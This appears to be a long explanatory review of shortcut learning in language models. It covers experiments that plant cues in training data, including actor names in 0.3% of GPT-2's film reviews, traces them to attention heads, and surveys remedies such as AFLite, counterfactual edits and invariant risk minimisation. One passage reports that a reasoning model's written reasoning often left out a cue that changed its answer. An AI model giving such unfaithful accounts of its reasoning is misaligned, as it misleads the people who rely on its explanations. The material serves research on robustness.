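The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples, about the most that the simple feature allows. When the researchers shuffled that feature among the examples, accuracy dropped to 50%, so the networks had ignored all the perfect features. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so they were able to learn the perfect ones. The networks trained with it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions.

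These networks were small and had not been pretrained. Larger image networks behaved similarly when each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. They used only the digit, although one could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Neither experiment involved text.

How easily a language model picks up a feature depends on what it learned before it saw the task. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easily it could be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence the new training data gave for it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words with the standard model, and concluded that RoBERTa only eventually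 comes to prefer linguistic features over surface ones.

More task data may also change which feature a model uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of training examples. Suppose a cue-based rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs another 0.5 bits per example because of its mistakes, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no extra bits. The cue-based rule needs fewer bits in total until N reaches 2,000, after which the intended rule needs fewer. With still more data, an even more complicated rule that exploits peculiarities of the training sources may need the fewest. In experiments with coloured digits, neural networks switched between features in the order that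 the theory predicts.

The theory describes an ideal learner, but the networks in the experiment by Shah and colleagues relied only on the simple feature, even with enough data to learn the complex ones in isolation. More data from the same source can therefore make the intended signal worth learning, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. It also makes weak cues easier to learn.

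### Inside a model: two actors' names

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue in film reviews and traced how the language model GPT-2 processed it. They put the name of one of two actors into 0.3% of the 24,862 reviews used to train the model. The "Good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "Bad" actor only in negative ones. They tested the model on short excerpts in which they could swap the names.

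| Excerpts | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every excerpt with a misleading name wrong. The excerpts were two sentences long and contained less evidence of the reviewer's opinion than a full review, which probably strengthened the cue.

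GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the predicted label comes from the vector of the last token. To find the heads responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name, and store the output of every component.
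3. Run the first version again with one component's output replaced by the stored one, and measure how far the scores of the two labels move.

One head in the last layer had the largest effect, and two in the layer before it had smaller ones. These "label heads" attended more to the planted name than to random names and pushed the prediction towards that name's label.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector for a name contains nothing about the words after it. In "the movie starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off immediately", the name could already favour "positive" before the model had processed the complaint. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model in effect decides on a label too early. This is a little strong, because later words can still change the outcome, and the model was right about more than half of the positive excerpts that named the "Bad" actor. When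 the researchers copied the activity of the label heads, and of the layer that feeds them, into runs with random names, accuracy on positive excerpts fell by 11.0 points. The name itself lowered it by 19.5 points, so some of the effect must have passed through other parts of the model.

They turned the finding into a way of detecting cues, called Head-based Token Attribution. It first selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label, then gives every token a score:

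score of a token = sum over the selected heads of (attention to the token × label push)

A token's label push is the difference the head would make between the two labels' scores if it passed on only that token's vector. If a name has a push of 4 and gets 0.5 of the head's attention, it adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 points to that difference. A word with the same push but 0.05 of the attention adds 0.2.

The method distinguished planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, with a clearer gap between their scores. It needs one run of the model per text, whereas LIME needed 3,000. In ordinary reviews, it also found the rating "4/10", a cue that earlier researchers had reported. It can mislead when a model stores a whole sentence's meaning in the vector for the full stop, because the full stop then appears to be the important token.

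Switching off the selected heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on excerpts with the original names changed by less than a point, so the heads contributed little else to this task. With the heads off, the "Bad" actor lowered accuracy on positive excerpts by less than a point, but the "Good" actor still lowered it by 11 points on negative ones. Models may also process other kinds of cue through different components.

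### Are larger models less prone?

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT with three much larger Llama models on subtler cues. In one dataset, every five-star review mentioned a country and every one-star review a city, with a graded mixture in between. Other cues were formal language, imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and praise for a beer's aroma when the task was to rate how it felt in the mouth. The researchers trained each model on data with one cue, then tested it once with the cue intact and once with the pattern reversed or rearranged. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost.

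| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" and 14 similar phrases | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual language | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, but Llama 2 13B lost more than Llama 2 7B in every row. Llama 3 was barely affected by the phrases and place names but was more sensitive than BERT to formality and to opinions about aroma. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can detect, and therefore misuse, subtler features. A small loss does not always indicate robustness. On the place-name data with the cue intact, Llama 2 7B had an F1 of only 0.459, compared with 0.652 for BERT, so it may have learned less from the data.

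The effect of model size is also hard to separate from that of pretraining. RoBERTa, which differs from BERT mainly in its pretraining, used fewer cues in the tests by Ravuru and Srivastava. In fake news detection, DistilBERT's performance fell more on new topics than a simple word-based classifier's did.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) learned from the same set of example conversations. All three picked up accidental patterns, such as giving short replies in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. These patterns affect written replies rather than classifications, but they come from the same kind of accidental link in training data.

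Large language models also learn associations that nobody planted. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely on associations between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, and do worse when a familiar form appears with a different subject. This explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers could not check whether those models had trained on the data containing these associations. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

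A model can also pick up a cue from a prompt without further training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in the solved examples of a prompt and found that larger models were more likely to use them. This is plausible, since a model that learns better from examples should also more readily learn accidental patterns in them. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), which mainly tested natural language inference, found that adding solved examples was not enough to stop models from using shortcuts.

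Reasoning models remained susceptible to such cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds, including misleading solved examples and a professor's supposed opinion. When a cue changed DeepSeek R1's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the output of a DeepSeek model without reasoning.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On questions they got wrong on their own, the models adopted a suggested answer more than half the time, whether it was right or wrong. As in GPT-2, a few attention heads carried much of the effect. Resetting these heads to the values they had when the prompt contained no cue corrected most of the errors that cues had caused, while resetting random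 heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The heads already existed after pretraining, so the models did not need flawed labelled examples to acquire them.

Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably help either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from several facts about them, some of which had little or no connection with the grades. When the researchers made the models reason for longer without solved examples, all of them became less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that the models moved from sensible first guesses to irrelevant facts. When the models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear trend. With solved examples in the prompt, the predictions followed hours of study more closely and the irrelevant facts less. These examples helped because they contained the real relationship, whereas those used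 by Tang and colleagues contained a planted one.

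## Remedies: changing the data, the training or the test

Most remedies change the training data so that a cue no longer helps. Niven and Kao did this for cues in the argument test's warrants by mirroring each item. Other remedies keep the data and change how the model learns. Researchers can also accept that models will learn some cues and build tests on which those cues do not raise the score.

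### Filtering out predictable examples

Deleting every example that a cue solves can turn the cue around, as with "never" in the invented dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes a few examples at a time and looks for cues again after each deletion. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common sense, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI and other datasets. It works as follows:

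1. Train a strong model, such as RoBERTa, on a tenth of the data. Discard that tenth and use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, provided they are above a set threshold, and return to step 2. Stop when too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

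In the invented dataset, "never" points to the right label in 800 pairs and the wrong one in 200. If AFLite deletes 100 of the 800 in each round, spread evenly over the labels, 200 will be left after six rounds. The cue is then right as often as it is wrong, so the classifiers can only guess and the filtering stops. By that point, AFLite has deleted 60% of the data to remove this one cue.

On SNLI, a strict version of the filter cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when the researchers trained and tested it on filtered data. With a random sample of 92,000 pairs, its accuracy was 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop.

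Some cues survived the filtering, since RoBERTa still scored 48.5% from the hypothesis alone, down from 72.0% but well above the one third expected by chance. AFLite's simple classifiers can detect only some patterns, and a fully trained model can find others. The filter also does not distinguish examples that contain cues from examples that are just easy. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter evidently removed many pairs whose labels were clear.

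A milder filter, which kept 182,000 pairs, improved results on HANS, which tests for reliance on misleading word overlap. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rules give the wrong answer.

| SNLI training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

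The correct label for all of these pairs is "no entailment", so a model that simply predicts "entailment" less often would also improve. Two of the three scores remain below the 50% expected from guessing.

Older filters replaced examples instead of deleting them. A program wrote new wrong answers until a classifier could no longer spot them. Le Bras and colleagues warn that this can create a new cue, because a later model may learn to tell machine-written text from human text. HellaSwag was built with such a filter, which may be one reason a small model trained only on its answer options scored 87%.

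### Editing examples until the label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, added examples instead of removing them. They asked online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Words the workers left unchanged, such as "horror" and "romantic", then appeared about equally often under both labels.

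The researchers compared two training sets of about 3,400 reviews. One contained only original reviews, and the other paired each original with its edited version.

| BERT tested on | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

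The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results matter most because no one had edited those texts. BERT lost 1.7 points on the original film reviews and gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on the other three sources.

In SNLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis, so that the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. A classifier trained on 8,300 hypotheses from the combined data scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI, while one trained on the same number of original hypotheses scored 60.2%. Kaushik and colleagues emphasise a larger fall, from 69%, but the classifier that scored 69% was trained on 500,000 pairs.

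The editors introduced patterns of their own. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, against 50% for chance. A word-based classifier trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals. Half the edits made reviews positive and half made them negative, so knowing that a review was edited doesn't help predict its label, but recognising an editor's favourite way of making a review negative does.

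The data for both tasks cost $10,778, and workers spent about five minutes on each review. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that such small edits also produce simplistic changes. They had a language model write looser variations, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than the hand-made edits did.

### Writing examples that fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the dataset ANLI, described in *Adversarial NLI*, by paying people to write examples that a model would get wrong. A writer received a premise and a label, wrote a hypothesis and saw the model's answer at once. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in the next two. Other workers checked the examples the model got wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the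 new data and repeated the process. The test sets contain only verified examples that the model had got wrong.

A writer who relies on "nobody" for contradictions will fail to fool the model, because it has already learned that cue. However, writers develop other habits while trying to fool the model, and it has not learned those. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the three test sets, where chance is 33%.

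| Input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, all data including ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only, all data including ANLI | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The old cues from SNLI and MultiNLI were useless on ANLI, but training on ANLI itself revealed new ones. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher with the premise than without it. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test sets. The test sets for those rounds consist of pairs that writers had already got RoBERTa to misclassify when given the premise, so a low score on them is partly a result of how people chose the examples.

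Adding ANLI to the older training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed its accuracy on SNLI's Hard pairs (84.5% to 84.7%).

### Adding a cue-only model during training

When new data is too expensive, researchers can change what the model learns from the old data. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a method called product of experts. They first trained a small model that saw only the cue, then held it fixed while they trained the main model. For each label y, they multiplied the main model's probability p(y) by the cue-only model's probability b(y), which is the same as adding the logarithms:

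log p̂(y) = log p(y) + log b(y) − constant

The constant makes the combined probabilities p̂ add up to 1. The training penalty depends on p̂, but training updates only the main model. At test time, the researchers drop the cue-only model and use p alone.

The reason for multiplying comes from Bayes' rule. Divide the input into the cue and everything else, called "rest", and suppose that the two are independent once the label is known. Then

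P(y | rest, cue) ∝ P(y | rest) · P(cue | y) ∝ P(y | rest) · P(y | cue) / P(y)

If all labels are equally common, P(y) makes no difference. The cue-only model supplies P(y | cue), so the main model can make the product correct by learning P(y | rest), the prediction from everything except the cue.

Of the 500 invented pairs whose hypothesis contains "never", 400 are contradictions. The cue-only model gives each of the 500 an 80% probability of contradiction. We assume the main model still gives each label 50%. With cross-entropy, a training example raises the score of its correct label by 1 minus the probability that label received.

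| Correct label | Pairs | Push per pair, ordinary training | Total | Push per pair, with the cue-only model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.2 | 80 |
| No contradiction | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.8 | 80 |

In ordinary training, the pushes towards "contradiction" outweigh the opposing pushes by 200 to 50, so the model learns to associate "never" with that label. Adding the cue-only model makes the pushes cancel out, and the main model then gets no benefit from using the word.

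The method's main weakness is that the main model learns less from pairs that can be solved from the cue. Such a pair pushes the main model only 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the cue-only model gave the right label a probability of 99%, the push would be 0.01, and the main model would learn almost nothing from the pair, even if the contradiction between its two sentences were instructive. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively shrinks the training set, and they would prefer a method that made the model solve such pairs by other means.

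For HANS, Clark and colleagues' cue-only model used measures of how many words the two sentences shared. Their method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which weighted each training example by 1 minus the cue-only model's probability for the correct label, scored higher than this on both, with 69.2% and 83.5%. These gains are uncertain, because scores varied a lot between runs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, an ordinary BERT scored only 52.4% on HANS, ten points below Clark and colleagues' 62.4%.

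The method can also overcorrect if the independence assumption is wrong. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues planted a cue and a second mark that showed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model in those cases. After the researchers removed the cue-only model, the main model gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when it should have been about 33%. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue-only model solved the problem in this experiment, but this version gained only 1.6 points on HANS.

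### Why the ordinary test score cannot show success

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that its method lowered accuracy on SNLI only from 89.3% to 89.1%. The method reweights training pairs and, despite the title, does not multiply probabilities. A pair gets less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is about it, whether or not that model is right. Pairs on which the model is confident but wrong therefore also get less weight, although they are the most useful for unlearning the cue.

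A loss of 0.2 points shows that the method did little harm on SNLI, but not that it worked. SNLI's test set contains the same cues as its training set, so a model that kept using them would lose nothing, while one that stopped might lose several points.

The paper also measured how often the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model, which fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The drop is hard to interpret because a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so 45% agreement could be close to a perfect classifier's rate or far below it. On 150 SNLI pairs with negation and many shared words, the new method scored 82.7% and ordinary training 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

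### Removing the cue from the model's representation

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tried to train a model not to encode the cues. Their model turned the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors, and a classifier compared the two. They added a second classifier that predicted the label from the hypothesis vector alone. They trained this classifier to predict the label more accurately, while training the part of the model that produced the vector to make that prediction harder.

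Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the second classifier did badly, as intended. The researchers then froze the hypothesis vectors and trained a new classifier on them, which did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The cues were still in the vectors, but the original classifier could no longer use them.

This does not prove that the full model still relied on the cues, since a model can store information it doesn't use. It is also unclear how much can be removed without harm, because words like "sleeping" are cues but also part of the hypothesis's meaning. Even vectors from an untrained network let a classifier predict 63.3% of the labels correctly, presumably because the word vectors fed into the network already contained the information.

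In a companion study, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on other inference data. The method beat ordinary training on 9 of 12 test sets, mostly by less than two points, and lowered the SNLI score by an average of 1.1 points. The researchers chose the settings separately for each test set using labelled examples from the same source, which would not be possible with an unknown source.

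### Looking for patterns that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the cue is not equally reliable. It looks for a classifier that could not be improved for any one environment by making all its predictions more or less confident. The usual version minimises

Σ over environments e of [Rₑ + λ · (slopeₑ)²]

Rₑ is the average training penalty in environment e. The slope measures how quickly Rₑ would change if all the model's scores were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. λ sets the weight of this second term.

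Suppose a cue gives the right label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that assigns 80% probability to the cue's label in both is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. The slopes are about +0.14 and −0.14, and with λ = 100 they add 3.8 to a total loss that would otherwise be about 1.0. If the intended signal is right 80% of the time in both environments, assigning 80% probability to its label gives slopes of zero and adds nothing.

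Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on cues that arose in three ways:

- The label determined the cue, through a word inserted into the text.
- A hidden factor influenced both the label and the cue.
- The researchers sampled more examples in which the cue and the label matched, as happens when a dataset is collected selectively.

One study of invariant risk minimization (IRM) used book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and reversed the cue in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data where the cue still worked, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

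The researchers also tried short biographies, in which gender is a natural cue to profession. They sampled the training data so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. They then tested on biographies where it never matched. Average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

IRM worked less well on actors' names in film reviews, the cue that Eshuijs and colleagues had traced inside GPT-2. Ordinary training gave 75.9% accuracy on reviews without a planted name and 57.4% on reviews with a misleading one. IRM with λ = 100 raised accuracy on the misleading reviews to 67.1% but lowered it to 71.6% on those without a planted name. It had evidently suppressed useful information along with the names, perhaps because a famous actor's name already carries associations that overlap with praise or criticism. A weaker setting, λ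 = 10, slightly improved overall accuracy but left the classifier more dependent on names.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the cue and varied its strength across environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of natural language inference in which IRM helped little when each environment was one of MultiNLI's genres. The writers' habits probably varied little between genres. The 2026 study also trained only a final layer on a frozen language model, so its results may not hold when the whole model is trained.

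### Cost and prior knowledge

The figures below come from different models and datasets, so they show only the rough size of each sacrifice.

| Remedy | What researchers must know | Main cost | Accuracy given up on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLite | nothing about the cue | up to five-sixths of SNLI's training pairs | unclear, since the 30-point drop was on a harder, filtered test |
| Counterfactual edits | what should change the label | about five minutes of work per review | 1.7 points (film reviews) |
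| Adversarial collection | nothing about the cue | three to six minutes per verified example | about 0.1 points (SNLI) |
| Product of experts | the cue itself | a small extra model | 1.3 points (MultiNLI) |
| Adversarial removal | which part of the input has the cue | an extra classifier | 0.7 points (SNLI) |
| IRM | sources in which the cue's strength differs | collecting or sorting the data by source | 2.2 to 11.7 points |

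The cheap methods require the most knowledge of the cues. Tools such as UNMASK can find some cues automatically, and switching off attention heads can weaken a cue without retraining. For a new task with unknown cues, editing the data or collecting it adversarially is safer if there is money for it, but the new data will need to be checked for cues too.

### Changing the test

A better test can show whether any of these remedies worked, though it does not make a model more reliable. One such test is the contrast set, a group of test examples that people have edited slightly, usually changing the right answer. Kaushik and colleagues' edited SNLI pairs can be used this way. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs but 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 15.4% on the edited pairs, because every new premise makes the old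 label wrong. BERT was therefore using the premise, though much less reliably than its ordinary score suggested.

Another approach is to split the data by source, so that no writer or publisher appears in both the training and test sets. ANLI's test set includes examples from writers whose work is not in the training data.

| RoBERTa trained on | All ANLI test examples | Examples by unseen writers |
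|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| The above, FEVER and ANLI rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| The above and ANLI round 3 | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The models probably learned some things specific to individual writers, because the gap appears only after RoBERTa has trained on ANLI and grows with the amount of ANLI data. BERT and XLNet, another language model, show similar gaps of three to five points. Nie and colleagues, however, call the difference negligible and conclude that their models do not depend too much on the writers' styles. A split like this takes almost no extra work if the collectors record who wrote each example, but it cannot reveal habits that all the writers share.

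Partial-input scores can reveal shared habits, and they are quick enough to compute that they can be published with every new dataset. In the 2026 experiment on SNLI, the hypothesis-only model trained in 0.2 hours and the full model in 3.2 hours. The partial-input model has to be trained on the new dataset itself, or it will miss new cues like those in ANLI. If the cues are in a part of the test that the task doesn't need, designers can remove that part, as answer matching does with multiple-choice options.
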